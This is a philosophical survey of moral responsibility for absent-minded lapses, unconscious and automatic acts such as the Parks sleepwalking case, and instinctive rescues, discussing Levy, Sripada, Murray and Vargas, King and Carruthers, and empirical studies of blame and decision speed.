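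Hartford doubts that knowledge matters as much as volitionists suppose. She compares people who knowingly do wrong with people who do the same thing without knowing that it is wrong. One of the knowing wrongdoers is ahead of her time, and feels guilty about something that the people around her do without a qualm. Hartford thinks we shouldn't blame her more than the others, and may even blame her less, because her guilt reflects a moral concern that they lack. This is a good reason to doubt that knowledge is what makes people blameworthy. It doesn't help to show that Randy is blameworthy, however, since Hartford prefers a quality-of-will theory, and his will was good.

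A less strict view requires only that the person have the relevant belief, even if it is not in his mind at the time. Ishtiyaque Haji gives the example of Tara, who drinks a third gin and tonic. She believes getting drunk is wrong but isn't thinking about it, and Haji holds that she may still be to blame. Randy likewise never stopped believing he had promised to buy bourbon. If someone outside the store had asked him whether he had any errands, he would have remembered at once. Levy objects that people can't deliberately guide what they do by a reason they are not aware of, so it is unreasonable to expect them to. The objection seems stronger for Randy than for Tara, who has her attention on the drink and could ask herself whether to have it.

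### Abilities he did not use

Other philosophers think it is enough that Randy could and should have remembered. George Sher describes a woman who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. The errand usually takes a few minutes, but a dispute at the school keeps her for hours, and she forgets the dog. Sher thinks someone can be responsible for such a lapse if it falls below the standard that applies to her, given the evidence she had, and if it results from the attitudes and traits that make her the person she is.

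Randy seems to meet these conditions. He had made the promise that morning, and the store was in front of him. His tendency to become absorbed in philosophy is probably a large part of who he is. But tracing the lapse to this trait does not show how much he values Al. It is not clear why someone should be blamed for the effects of a trait that is harmless in itself and that he may have no reason to change.

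Randolph Clarke, whose example of a forgotten errand inspired Bourbon, emphasizes ability more. Randy usually remembers what he has promised to do, and nothing prevented him from remembering this time. Clarke would probably excuse him if he had just witnessed a terrible accident, since we can't reasonably expect people to use all their abilities at such a time. Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless ask instead whether Randy had an earlier opportunity to make forgetting less likely. Unlike the volitionists, they don't require him to have consciously decided against taking it. He could have written himself a note, and he knew in a general way that people forget errands. Whether that is enough depends on how obvious the risk was, and for a short trip past the store it was probably slight.

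Santiago Amaya and John Doris call some slips "performance mistakes". A mother who has agreed to take her baby to daycare may drive straight to work instead, because that is what she does on other days. She has the right values, intends to do the right thing, and is quite able to drive to the daycare centre. She goes wrong only in carrying out her intention. Amaya and Doris argue that the usual excuses don't apply to her, since nobody forced her, she wasn't ill, and she knew she had a baby to drop off. They conclude that someone like her can be responsible for such a mistake, and they would presumably say the same of Randy.

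The lack of a familiar excuse may only mean that our list of excuses is incomplete. Rudy-Hiller has argued that slips like these are blameless because we can't reasonably expect people to avoid them. A person can make a special effort to remember if he realises that he needs to, but Randy had no sign that his memory was about to fail. When he put down the phone he knew, as anyone setting out on an errand does, that he had to pay some attention to it. But by the time he passed the store, he had forgotten both the errand and the need to attend to it.

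### Vigilance as a kind of control

Murray and Vargas hold that responsibility requires control, and they argue that Randy had it because control includes more than making decisions. People can attend to only a little of what is around them, and they have to postpone most of what they plan to do. Habit can take Randy to his office without much thought, but to buy the bourbon he has to interrupt the habit. He can do this because of a system psychologists call cognitive control. When he makes his promise, this system stores a plan and links it to a cue, the sight of the store. If all goes well, seeing the store brings the plan to mind, and the system then biases him toward stopping rather than walking on.

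This system supports what they call "vigilance", a capacity to become consciously aware of moral or prudential considerations that bear on what one ought to do. Randy has this capacity but uses it badly, and they think he is to blame because it was reasonable to demand that he use it better. If asked whether Randy controls his own cognitive control, they reply that the system is part of his control, so no further agent has to operate it.

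Faye is out of work and needs money for her family. She walks past a store where, unknown to her, she would have won a large cash prize as the millionth customer. Like Randy, she misses an opportunity by walking past, but nobody could criticise her, because she could not have discovered the prize however alert she had been. Randy already had the information he needed and failed to keep it in mind.

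Vigilance also comes in degrees. If Randy remembers to buy a brown liquor but mistakenly comes back with scotch, how badly he has failed depends on what Al needed the bottle for.

Murray and Vargas argue that the demand on Randy is reasonable because of the kind of person he wants to be. Someone who wants to be a reliable friend wants others to count on him, and invites them to complain when he lets them down. He can reject a demand if he has good reason to refuse the role, as a man with no sense of direction can refuse to guide a group around a foreign city. He also has an excuse if something outside him prevents him from using his competence. Otherwise, he signals by accepting the blame that he has the competence others expect, even though he failed to use it this time.

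It is unclear, however, what we may demand. Suppose Randy remembers 99 errands out of every 100 and has five a week. If the lapses are independent, he has about a 93% chance of forgetting at least one in a year. He easily meets a demand that he be reliable, even though he forgot the bourbon, but hardly anyone could keep meeting a demand to remember every errand. Murray and Vargas themselves say that one bad pass by the basketball player LeBron James would not make anybody doubt his competence. By the same reasoning, a man with Randy's record has little need to defend his reputation by accepting blame, yet he still broke his promise to Al.

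Murray and Vargas could answer that Randy was able to remember on each occasion, even though he was bound to fail on some. They distinguish the sense of "capable" that applies when we ask whether a dam can hold back a flood from the one that applies when we ask whether an author can meet a deadline. We may say that the author can meet it while confidently predicting that she won't. This is an accurate description of how people talk about abilities, but a critic can ask why it is fair to blame someone for failing to use an ability when he didn't know he was failing. Murray and Vargas leave it to other theories to explain why blame and sanctions are appropriate. Their account makes good sense of the thought that Randy should have remembered and that Faye could not have known, but the step from there to resentment still needs a defence.

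Their appeal to vigilance also does not make tracing unnecessary. In *The Place of the Trace*, Murray argues that a control theory needs tracing to explain some kinds of negligence. If Randy had deliberately got drunk before setting out, for example, we would naturally criticise him for drinking, not for failing to notice the store.

### What Randy's attention was doing

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Responsibility*, Sripada (2025) attributes Randy's forgetting the bourbon to where his attention went. On one leading model, the mind keeps a "priority map" that scores each thing a person could attend to by how valuable attending to it would be. Attention then goes to whatever scores highest. The value depends on the person's own aims, so for someone fascinated by omissions, thoughts about them will score high.

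Suppose, using invented numbers, that thoughts about the paper score 8 for most of the journey and thoughts about bourbon score 3. This is sensible because Randy can't do anything about the bourbon yet. As he reaches the store, a moment's thought about bourbon would take almost no effort and would let him keep his promise, so its score should rise to about 9. But it stays at 3, so he keeps thinking about the paper and walks past.

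Sripada distinguishes building the map from using it to choose. Processes inaccessible to Randy build the map from many cues, such as where he is and what has been rewarding in the past. A rapid decision then settles what he attends to, and Sripada counts this decision as something Randy himself does. Randy had no sense of choosing his paper over Al, but people generally experience attending as something they do, unlike digestion.

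This account can support the view that Randy had control. The map usually changes when his circumstances give him a reason to attend to something else, and learning keeps it roughly in line with his aims. On another day, the sight of the store would have raised the score for bourbon. A process that adjusts to reasons in this way seems to be the kind control theorists look for. Sripada thinks Murray and Vargas take broadly this position.

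The same account can also support an excuse. Randy's map was wrong by his own standards, because keeping his promise mattered more to him at that moment than another minute on his paper. He chose based on a false estimate, rather like a doctor who checks the patient's chart but gives the wrong blood because the laboratory made a rare mistake. We excuse the doctor because her ignorance isn't her fault. If Randy isn't to blame for the error in his map, perhaps his ignorance excuses him too.

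The two sides can agree about everything that happened in Randy's head. They disagree about whether the processes that build his map are part of his own agency or a source of information he relies on. The comparison with the laboratory supports the second view, but it is not exact. The laboratory's methods have nothing to do with the doctor's aims, while Randy's map comes from his own interests and experience. On the other hand, the doctor could order a second test, while Randy can check his map only by attending to something ranked too low on it.

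The model is more helpful for deciding whether a lapse expresses someone's values. If Randy cared so little about Al that he valued another minute on his paper more than keeping his promise, the map was accurate and his forgetting reflects his priorities. His forgetting doesn't reflect them if the map had not been updated to match what he cares about. The evidence for the model is indirect because much of it comes from experiments on where people look, and researchers assume that attention to thoughts and memories works similarly.

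### Competence in carrying out one's will

Perhaps blame doesn't always concern what someone values. Madigan (2023) argues in *Two Dimensions of Responsibility* that people also respond to "competence of will", meaning how skilfully someone turns his will into action. He thinks performance often matters in itself, whereas on a pure quality-of-will theory it matters only for what it reveals about a person's heart or mind.

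He asks us to compare two performers who care equally and try equally hard. One gives a superb performance and the other fumbles his lines. The audience admires the first and is angry with the second, although their wills are the same. To make sure that people aren't just responding to the result, he imagines a kicker in American football who badly mishits the ball. A hawk catches it and drops it between the posts, so his team wins. The fans have good reason to celebrate, but it would be strange to praise the kicker.

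Madigan adds two moral examples, since one might reply that moral praise and blame differ from the kinds found in sport and the theatre. In Tolstoy's *War and Peace*, Pierre orders reforms to help the peasants on his estates, but he manages them so badly that the peasants end up working harder. Madigan thinks Pierre deserves pity more than admiration. Professor Chaos, a character in the television series *South Park*, wants to ruin his town and tries to do so by switching the knives and forks in restaurants. Laughing at him seems more fitting than resenting him.

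A quality-of-will theorist need not accept that only competence makes the difference in these examples. Pierre toured his estates without finding out how the peasants lived, which may suggest he cared more about feeling generous than about them. It is also hard to believe that someone who regards moving cutlery as a great evil has the will of an ordinary villain. The kicker is a clearer example because we can easily suppose he cared as much as anyone.

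Madigan suggests that we care about competence because we have to live and work together, and joint efforts fail unless people do their part well enough. This fits Bourbon, because Al wanted Randy to bring a bottle for making an Old Fashioned, and good intentions can't replace the bourbon. Madigan also points out that we often get angry with people because we think they can do better, which may be why Al is annoyed. He would be less annoyed with someone who could never remember anything, though he would also be less likely to ask that person to bring the bottle.

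But Madigan finds it plausible that guilt, resentment and indignation are appropriate only when someone has shown ill will or too little good will. If so, these reactions are not appropriate towards Randy, whose good will we have assumed, though Al may still be exasperated with him, as players are with a teammate who drops an easy catch. Talbert could agree with nearly all of this. So competence of will explains why Al has a complaint even though Randy cares about him, but it does not justify the moral blame that Talbert denies.

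### How people judge forgetting

Both sides appeal to what people ordinarily think, which Murray and colleagues tested in three online experiments. In the first two, Randy's wife asks him to pick up ingredients for a friend's birthday cake on his way home. Just before he gets into his car, he receives a phone call that preoccupies him so much that he drives past the shop. The researchers varied how much he cared about the errand and how stressful the call was. In the second experiment, for example, he learns either that he is losing his job or that he probably won't get a promotion that would have paid for a holiday. In the third, he forgets to submit a travel form at work, either because his father is in hospital with chest pain or because his brother can't use a football ticket.

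Participants generally held Randy at least somewhat responsible, even when he cared and was under stress. They blamed him less when he was under more stress, and usually a little less when he cared more. The table gives the share of the variation in their blame ratings that each factor explained, leaving aside the effect of the other.

| Experiment | Participants | Explained by care | Explained by stress |
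|---|---|---|---|
| Cake ingredients, first version | 281 | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Cake ingredients, second version | 399 | 3.4% | 15.2% |
| Travel form | 387 | 0.3% | 36.0% |

Murray and colleagues overstate their results when they say in their abstract that how much Randy cared did not affect judgments of responsibility. Care had a small but statistically significant effect on blame in the first two experiments, and on judgments of guilt and moral responsibility in the third. The only judgments it did not significantly affect were those of blame and fault in the third experiment.

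They argue that the results favour theories based on capacity, because stress makes it harder to use one's abilities, and count against theories based on care. The results do suggest that most people don't share Talbert's verdict. The results also make it difficult to dismiss these cases as too rare to matter, as Doris has done elsewhere, since participants in the first experiment rated Randy's mistake as fairly common, between 5.3 and 5.7 out of 7.

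The comparison between stress and care is less convincing. The researchers varied how much Randy cared about the cake or the conference, not how much he cared about his wife or his boss. Randy could think a party doesn't need a cake and still take his wife's request seriously. The stress is also hard to separate from what he cares about, because it came from having a father in hospital. His father deserves his attention more than a travel form does, so participants may have excused Randy because he was thinking about the right thing. Murray and colleagues consider whether participants treated stress as a sign of what Randy cares about, and reply that his care for the errand should then have had a larger effect. This doesn't follow if participants were judging his priorities as a whole.

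"I forgot" may also be a worse excuse than people expect. In *Forgetting and blame*, Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) ran seven experiments with 6,181 participants in total. Under ordinary circumstances, people who attributed a failure to forgetting received more blame than they otherwise would have. This seemed to be because participants tended to think the person who forgot could and should have prevented the failure. The finding fits the idea that we expect people to manage their memories, whether or not we doubt their good will.

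Irving, Murray and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Catch-22 Of Forgetfulness* that judgments of character also affect blame for mental mistakes, in two ways. People use what they know of someone's character as evidence of what was going on in his mind, and they also blame him more or less for the character itself. If this is right, some of the blame Randy receives may depend on what people suppose he is like, even when they are told that he cares.

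Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong found that forgetting did reduce blame when the person had made an effort to remember. Both sides can explain this. If Randy had written "bourbon" on his hand, he would have done more to prevent the lapse and given Al better evidence that the promise mattered to him. Forgetting also reduced blame when the person had a cognitive impairment that made remembering harder. This favours theories based on capacity, because an impaired memory doesn't make anyone more caring. But a quality-of-will theorist would also expect less blame, because the impairment makes forgetting much weaker evidence that someone doesn't care.

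## A sleepwalker's killing and whether consciousness is needed

Early on 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old man from Ontario, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, who were asleep. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law. Then he drove to a police station and said that he had just killed two people. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Parks* (1992), he was under great stress. He had gambled on horses, stolen about $30,000 from his employer and lost his job. But he got on very well with his wife's parents, who stood by him. His mother-in-law called him the "gentle giant", and the couple were expecting him for supper that day to discuss his problems.

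Randy was awake when he forgot the bourbon, but Parks said he was sleepwalking when he killed his mother-in-law. If he was, hardly anyone would take the killing to show that he hated her. Levy thinks that what excuses Parks also excuses many people who are awake.

### The acquittal

Five doctors testified for the defence that Parks had been sleepwalking, and the prosecution called no expert to contradict them. One explained that during deep sleep the part of the brain that controls thought and voluntary movement is effectively in a coma, while older structures can still allow a person to move about and react. Another said there was no evidence that anyone could form a plan while awake and carry it out asleep. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder.

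The Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether sleepwalking was a "disease of the mind", which would have meant a verdict of not guilty by reason of insanity. It upheld the full acquittal, although two judges wanted the trial judge to consider imposing conditions to protect the public. Justice La Forest explained that automatism is not strictly a defence, because the prosecution must always prove that the accused acted voluntarily, and a sleepwalker does not. He added that a court might classify sleepwalking differently on other evidence. In a similar English case, a man hit a sleeping friend with a video recorder. A doctor testified that the cause was a brain abnormality that could recur, and the verdict was not guilty by reason of insanity.

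This reason for acquittal does not apply to most automatic acts. A man who interrupts a colleague without noticing still acts voluntarily in the legal sense, so Levy needs a further argument to excuse him.

### What has to be conscious

Levy, in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014), argues that people are responsible for an act only if they are conscious of the facts that give it its moral character. The exact thesis, quoted in Caruso's *Précis of Neil Levy's Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2015), concerns what the agent takes those facts to be. Parks was not conscious that he was stabbing an innocent person or that she was begging him to stop. Levy presents this awareness as necessary for responsibility, not sufficient. He also thinks nobody is ever truly responsible for anything, for separate reasons to do with luck.

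The thesis doesn't require people to know why they act. In a 1973 experiment, students at a Princeton seminary walked across campus to give a talk and passed a man slumped in a doorway, moaning and coughing. Only 10% of those told to hurry stopped to help, compared with 63% of those under no time pressure. The students may not have realised how much the hurry affected them. But if they knew they were walking past someone who seemed to need help, they knew the fact that made it wrong, and Levy thinks this is enough awareness for responsibility.

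Caruso accepts Levy's thesis but argues that Levy should excuse more people than he does, because so much of what moves us lies outside awareness. Levy replies that something can influence how a person weighs the facts without hiding the facts from them. This is a fair reply for the students who saw that the man was in trouble. But if hurrying kept other students from realizing this, they lacked the awareness Levy requires.

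It also doesn't matter when exactly a decision becomes conscious. Benjamin Libet found that the brain activity that precedes a hand movement began about 350 milliseconds before people reported an urge to move. In a later experiment, brain activity predicted which of two buttons people would press about seven seconds in advance, but with only about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Shepherd and Levy (2020), in *Consciousness and Morality*, point out that nobody could drive if people couldn't respond to anything that happened in the seven seconds before they acted. They think the activity probably reflected an inclination that people could still revise.

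In Levy's sense, a person is conscious of a fact when it is "personally available", which doesn't require a particular feeling. The fact must be guiding what the person does or thinks, and ordinary cues must easily bring it to mind without a leading question. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, discuss Levy's example of a woman who forgets her wedding anniversary and arranges to go out with friends. While dressing, she chooses the necklace her husband gave her on their first anniversary. Her knowledge of the date guides this choice, but she has seen her husband, the calendar and the wedding photographs without remembering. The knowledge therefore isn't personally available, and Levy thinks she isn't responsible for forgetting.

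### From awareness to the whole person

Levy relies on global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. According to this theory, the brain contains many specialised systems, and information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among them, including to those for planning, memory and speech. Other information can still affect behaviour, but fewer systems can use it.

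Suppose a man is about to make a joke about a colleague's accent. If he is aware that she is standing behind him, this fact can interact with his liking for her, his memory of how people reacted to the last such joke, and his wish to be a decent boss, any of which might stop him. If he is unaware of her, her presence can't interact with any of these.

Levy's argument also relies on a view of the self. *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility, by Neil Levy*, a review of the book in The Philosophers' Magazine, explains that he identifies a person's real self with all of her attitudes taken together. An attitude can represent her only after it has been checked against the others, and only conscious information can be checked against them all. So if she is unaware of what makes her act good or bad, the act doesn't express her outlook as a whole. When Parks stabbed his mother-in-law, his concern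 for her could not influence what he did.

Levy makes a similar argument about control. A learner driver practises changing gear until each movement triggers the next. Levy calls such a learned sequence an "action script", and thinks scripts can run without consciousness. Caruso reports one of Levy's examples, in which a woman who had taken a sleeping pill got out of bed and sent three emails in six minutes, inviting friends to dinner and drinks the next day. She remembered nothing afterwards. Scripts can respond only to the kinds of cue that practice has built into them, as Parks responded to the layout of the streets. A script that carries on while a woman begs for her life clearly fails Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness to reasons.

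### Skills, habits and absent-minded harm

The thesis excuses very little skilled action. To be responsible for speeding past a school, a driver only has to be aware that she is driving fast and that there is a school. She need not be aware of how her foot is moving on the pedal. Likewise, the man who shoves his way across the subway carriage knows that he is shoving people, even if he doesn't know about the toe.

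Habits divide in the same way. Someone who lights a cigarette beside a baby out of habit usually knows that the baby is there, but the British driver at Calais may not realise for a minute or two that he is on the wrong side of the road. Until he does, Levy has to excuse him, unless he is to blame for something earlier, such as ignoring a warning sign. If Yuko doesn't know that she smiles at strangers, she deserves no credit for it either. The man who interrupts his junior colleague is harder to classify. He was probably aware that she hadn't finished if he raised his voice to be heard over her, but probably not if he had stopped listening and took her pause for the end.

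Levy's view is most lenient toward people who do harm absent-mindedly. It excuses Randy, for example, unless he knowingly neglected some precaution before he forgot the bourbon.

King and Carruthers think Levy must also deny Huckleberry Finn any credit, because Huck doesn't know what moves him to lie, but this doesn't seem to follow. Huck knows that his lie keeps Jim out of the slave hunters' hands, which is a large part of what makes it right. Levy requires the agent to be aware of such facts under an appropriate description, and Huck also describes his act as robbing Miss Watson. But he has just heard Jim call him his only friend, so it is hard to believe that he can describe it only as robbery. Ted, who buys a drink for a friend in distress while believing that drinking is immoral, easily meets Levy's condition.

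### What sleep switched off

King and Carruthers also think Parks was not responsible, but for a different reason. Studies of sleepwalkers have found activity in pathways that link sensation to movement, while most of the cortex, including the areas used to make decisions, remains shut down. Most of the networks that evaluate things are inactive too. King and Carruthers conclude that Parks is excused because his actions bypassed his values and his capacity to decide, not merely because their causes were unconscious.

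Parks's case can't show which explanation is right, because he lacked both awareness and the use of his values. The case of the woman who sent emails in her sleep has the same limitation. Her invitations may have fitted her values, since she probably likes having friends to dinner, but it would still be odd for her friends to thank her for thinking of them. So an act's agreement with someone's values isn't enough, but we still can't tell whether the act must also involve awareness or be influenced by those values. To decide, we need a case in which a person's values influence what she does while she is unaware of the facts that matter.

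### Evaluation before awareness

King and Carruthers think this happens all the time in attention. At a party, someone absorbed in one conversation may hear her name in another. Before she noticed it, some process must have been monitoring the other conversations and treated her name as more relevant than what her friend was saying. They cite evidence that this process assesses unattended sights, sounds and memories against a person's standing goals and values. They consider the resulting shift of attention a real, though unconscious, decision.

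King and Carruthers apply this to the woman with the necklace. Seeing the date on the calendar may have activated her knowledge that it was her anniversary, but that knowledge may then have lost the competition for her attention because she was busy arranging her evening. If so, she forgot partly because of how she ranked the anniversary against her evening plans. They admit this shows only that the anniversary lost to her other concerns in those circumstances, not that she cares too little about her marriage. They would be more understanding if she had been preoccupied with a crisis at work than with her fantasy football league.

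King and Carruthers accept an unsettling implication for parents who forget a child in a hot car. Suppose a father takes out his keys at the office and this activates his belief that his child is still in the car, but his attention stays on the meeting he is late for. They say he may have lacked proper concern for the child in those circumstances. If the belief was never activated, they agree that his failure to attend to it reflects no judgment about its importance. Usually nobody can tell whether the belief was activated.

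This conclusion about the father is hard to accept even if the belief was activated. As Sripada's account of Randy showed, the process that ranks things for attention can make mistakes by the person's own standards. The father's brain much more likely misjudged how urgent the belief was than he briefly valued a meeting above his child's life. Levy could add that someone's own name is the kind of heavily practised cue that a script might detect, so noticing it at a party doesn't show that unconscious processes can weigh whatever a person cares about. Still, the research makes it hard to maintain that all unconscious processes are as unresponsive to our values as Parks's sleepwalking was, since the woman's ranking may be accurate even if the father's is not.

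Criminal law generally treats people as reckless if they are aware of a serious risk and ignore it, and as negligent if they should have been aware of it but weren't. King and Carruthers think there is a case between the two, in which someone's knowledge of a risk is activated but seems too unimportant to reach awareness. They consider him more culpable than someone to whom the risk never occurred at any level. This is reasonable in principle, but a court would have no obvious way of identifying him.

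### If there are no conscious attitudes

King and Carruthers had already made a more radical challenge in *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness* (2012). They argued that there may be no conscious attitudes of the relevant kinds, and that a theory of responsibility should not depend on their existence. Suppose a guest leaves a party early because she is angry with the host. She may notice a tight feeling and the words "I've had enough" going through her mind, and infer from these that she is angry and has decided to go. If people know their own decisions only in this indirect way, a theory that requires conscious decisions would excuse everyone.

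Levy replies in *A role for consciousness after all* (2012) that awareness of an attitude's content is what matters, however a person comes by it, because this awareness changes how she behaves. The guest may have no direct access to her anger, but if she knows that she is leaving a friend to walk home alone, she can take that into account. This reply succeeds because Levy's thesis is about facts. The same point weakens part of King and Carruthers's later criticism, because Levy can also reject the "consciousness condition" they rejected in 2022. That condition requires a person to be conscious of the main psychological causes of her action, including her goals and the beliefs that guide it.

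### All of the self or part of it

The most doubtful step in Levy's argument is his claim that an act can express a person only if it can be checked against all of her attitudes. Sripada, who argued against Levy that people can be responsible without awareness, holds that one care is enough if it influences the act in the right way. A care can do this without the person noticing, as Yuko's concern for other people may have done when it made smiling a habit for her.

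People also respond to facts they could not report. The storyteller who breaks off because his listeners are uncomfortable may be aware only that something feels wrong, but he still seems considerate because he responded to their discomfort. Levy might answer that the feeling makes enough of their discomfort available to the storyteller. But if a vague feeling is enough, many biased decisions will also meet Levy's condition, since an employer may have a vague bad feeling about an applicant.

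The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that an unconscious attitude may count as approved by a person's other attitudes if they don't oppose it, since a serious enough conflict would presumably make her aware of it. This is like Frankfurt's idea that someone can be satisfied with a motive just by having no interest in changing it, and it has a similar weakness. An attitude may go unopposed because it agrees with everything else the person values, or because nothing alerted her to the conflict, as with the employer who has never suspected her own bias.

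Integration also comes in degrees. King and Carruthers compare a harried interviewer, who turns down a Black applicant because he "doesn't feel right for the job", with one who reflects and decides that he doesn't want Black people in his company. The second decision draws on more of what the interviewer believes and values. King and Carruthers think both interviewers are to blame, the second much more so. Levy can accept that awareness varies, but he needs a threshold below which nobody is responsible, and his argument doesn't clearly provide one. Even someone who decides consciously, but in a few seconds, will check the decision against only some of their values.

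Reflection can also make an act less revealing. As King and Carruthers note, someone may choose his words carefully to hide feelings that would show in an unguarded remark. An employer's gracious rejection letter has passed a thorough check against his other attitudes, including his wish to seem fair, yet his expression when the applicant walked in may have been better evidence of what he thought of her. Levy can say that the letter expresses more of the employer, but whether he has any contempt for her is a question about only one part of him.

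### What each side can concede

King and Carruthers can agree with Levy about the sleepwalker, the sleep emailer and any lapse in which the relevant belief was never activated. They also accept that awareness often makes a person more blameworthy, as when someone works out which words will hurt most instead of snapping after a hard day. Levy can agree with them about nearly all skilled and habitual conduct in which people know what they are doing, even if they have never examined their motives. He can also accept that unconscious processes assess what matters to a person, and that the results may help others predict what she will do.

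They still disagree about people like the woman with the necklace, if seeing the date activated her knowledge and the ranking that kept it from her attention was accurate. In that case, her husband would be right to think the anniversary mattered less to her this year than an evening with friends. Levy could allow the husband to be disappointed but would deny that he may blame her for forgetting, because she never had the chance to weigh the anniversary against everything else she cares about.

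## A rescue made without thinking and how observers judge quick acts

Christine Marty, a 21-year-old college student, rescued a 69-year-old who was trapped in a car and drowning in a flash flood. "I'm thankful I was able to act and not think about it," she said afterwards. The Carnegie Hero Fund Commission gave her its medal, which goes to civilians in the United States and Canada who risk their lives to an extraordinary degree to save someone they are not responsible for protecting.

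Levy could praise the rescuer as readily as anyone, since she knew that someone was drowning. But by her own account she did not ask herself whether to help. Most people would probably admire her more for that, though it might seem to make the rescue less her own. Psychologists have studied how such rescuers decide and why observers infer so much from a quick decision.

### What rescuers say afterwards

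Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, collected 51 published statements in which rescuers who had received medals explained why they had helped. They compared these with 50 statements from other people, half describing a time when following intuition had worked out well and half a time when careful reasoning had. Online participants rated all the statements from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). The rescuers' statements averaged 2.6, close to the 2.8 for statements about intuition and far from the 6.2 for statements about reasoning. All but four of the rescuers' statements fell on the intuitive side of the scale.

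The rescuers may have acted without thinking because they had no time to think. To check this, the researchers asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the emergencies and estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases the typical estimate was at least a minute, and rescuers judged to have more time did not sound more deliberate. But the people making these estimates were sitting at a computer, and someone looking at a burning car may well believe she has only seconds.

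Rand and Epstein admit that memories of such events may be distorted, that only some recipients gave interviews, and that people's descriptions may not match what went on in their minds. Recipients may also say "I just did it" out of modesty when a reporter calls them heroes. The Commission gives medals only to people who acted, so the sample excludes anyone who jumped back by instinct or who thought it over and stayed on the bank. The study therefore can't be used to determine whether people who don't think are more likely to help.

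"Without thinking" may also be too strong. Kermit Kubitz, aged 60, grappled with a man who had just stabbed a girl in a bakery, and the man stabbed him too. Kubitz said he acted on instinct, but he also remembered thinking that he had to get the man out of the door and that the man could kill him. So he noticed the danger and thought about what to do, though he doesn't seem to have considered whether to intervene.

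A quick rescue can also depend on training the rescuer began years earlier. *Situational awareness and situational heroism*, a study of testimonies from the 2019 terror attack at London Bridge, reports that a rescuer named Frost had trained himself while growing up in South Africa to override his fear when someone else was in need. His reaction resembles that of the teacher who decided years ago to let her pupils finish their sentences. Bratman could say that Frost's reaction expresses a policy, and Frankfurt could say that Frost approved of it, although he did so long before the attack.

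For rescuers without such a history, it would help to know whether they are unusually caring in the rest of their lives. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns* used personality tests and other measures to study 347 people who had done something extraordinarily altruistic, and found that unselfish traits set them apart. But only 27 of them were heroic rescuers, and their rescues may have changed them before they were tested.

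### Is helping everyone's first impulse?

A rescue would reveal less about Marty in particular if nearly everyone's first impulse were to help. In 2012 David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak argued that people are intuitively cooperative and become more selfish when they reflect. In one of their experiments, each member of a group of four decided how much of their money to put into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and shared out equally. A player who puts in a dollar gets only 50 cents of it back, so selfish players contribute nothing. People who had to decide within ten seconds contributed more than people who had to wait.

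Rand and his colleagues explain this with the "social heuristics hypothesis". Helping usually benefits the helper in daily life, because we meet the same people again and they remember what we did. It therefore becomes a habit, and people follow it even where it doesn't benefit them, unless they stop to think. Rand and Epstein suggest that heroic rescues may be an extreme case of this. If so, Marty, like the British driver at Calais, followed a habit in a place where it could have killed her. The habit might still have grown out of concern for others, as Yuko's smile did, or equally out of the advantages of being helpful.

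The laboratory evidence has not held up well. In 2017 Samantha Bouwmeester, Peter Verkoeijen and colleagues published a replication by 21 laboratories. About two thirds of the participants under time pressure failed to answer in time. When the laboratories excluded these people, as the original analysis had, the hurried group contributed about 10 percentage points more. When they included everyone, the difference disappeared. Excluding slow participants could produce a difference by itself if generous people tend to decide faster. In that case a quick contribution would be a sign of generosity, even though hurrying people does not make them generous.

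Meta-analyses disagree about whether intuition makes people more cooperative. Rand combined 67 studies in 2016 and found about 17% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition, in games where cooperating could not benefit the player later. In 2020 Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments and found a smaller effect, with no clear effect once they excluded six experiments that had prompted people to rely on emotion over reason. Such a prompt may hint at what the experimenter hopes to see. The claim that people in general help by instinct is therefore doubtful, so a quick rescue may reveal more about the individual rescuer.

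### Speed as a sign of certainty

Observers treat the speed of a decision as evidence of character. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) asked 119 people to read about Justin and Nate, who each find a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decides quickly what to do, while Nate decides only after long and careful deliberation. Participants who read that both men handed in the wallets thought Justin had the better character, while those who read that both men kept the money thought he had the worse one.

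The researchers compare a decision to a tug-of-war, which ends quickly if one motive is much stronger than its rival. An observer can therefore infer from a quick decision that the person was certain, and from her certainty that her motives conflicted little. They tested this with 553 students, who read about Pamela, a struggling mother of two. Her rich employer, whose interest in her son makes her uneasy, offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She takes either three seconds or three days to answer. When she accepted in three seconds, students judged her character more harshly than when she took three days, and thought she was more motivated by money. When she refused in three seconds, they thought she was more protective of her son than when she took three days. They also judged her character more favorably, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

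The speed of a decision can mislead observers about how much someone cares. Like the length of a tug-of-war, it depends on how evenly matched the opposing sides are and is a poor guide to the strength of either. A strong swimmer with a modest concern for strangers may dive in at once because she has little to fear, while a man who can barely swim may hesitate although he cares far more. Critcher and colleagues mention similar cases, such as someone who returns a wallet quickly because the money doesn't tempt him, or who decides quickly because he hasn't understood the question.

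They also point out that their experiments don't cover people forced by circumstances to decide quickly, as many rescuers are. Observers might discount a forced choice because the person had no time to think, or they might find it especially revealing because pretending would have taken time too.

### Being sure and being swept away

An earlier experiment seems to contradict these results. Pizarro, Uhlmann and Salovey (2003), in *Asymmetry in Judgments of Moral Blame and Praise*, gave 189 Yale students short stories about acts that someone did either deliberately or on an uncontrollable impulse. In stories of this kind, Jack smashes the window of a car parked too close to his, either calmly or in overwhelming anger, or he gives a homeless man his only jacket in freezing weather, either deliberately or out of overwhelming sympathy. Students blamed people less for impulsive bad acts than for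 deliberate ones, but praised impulsive good acts about as much as deliberate ones.

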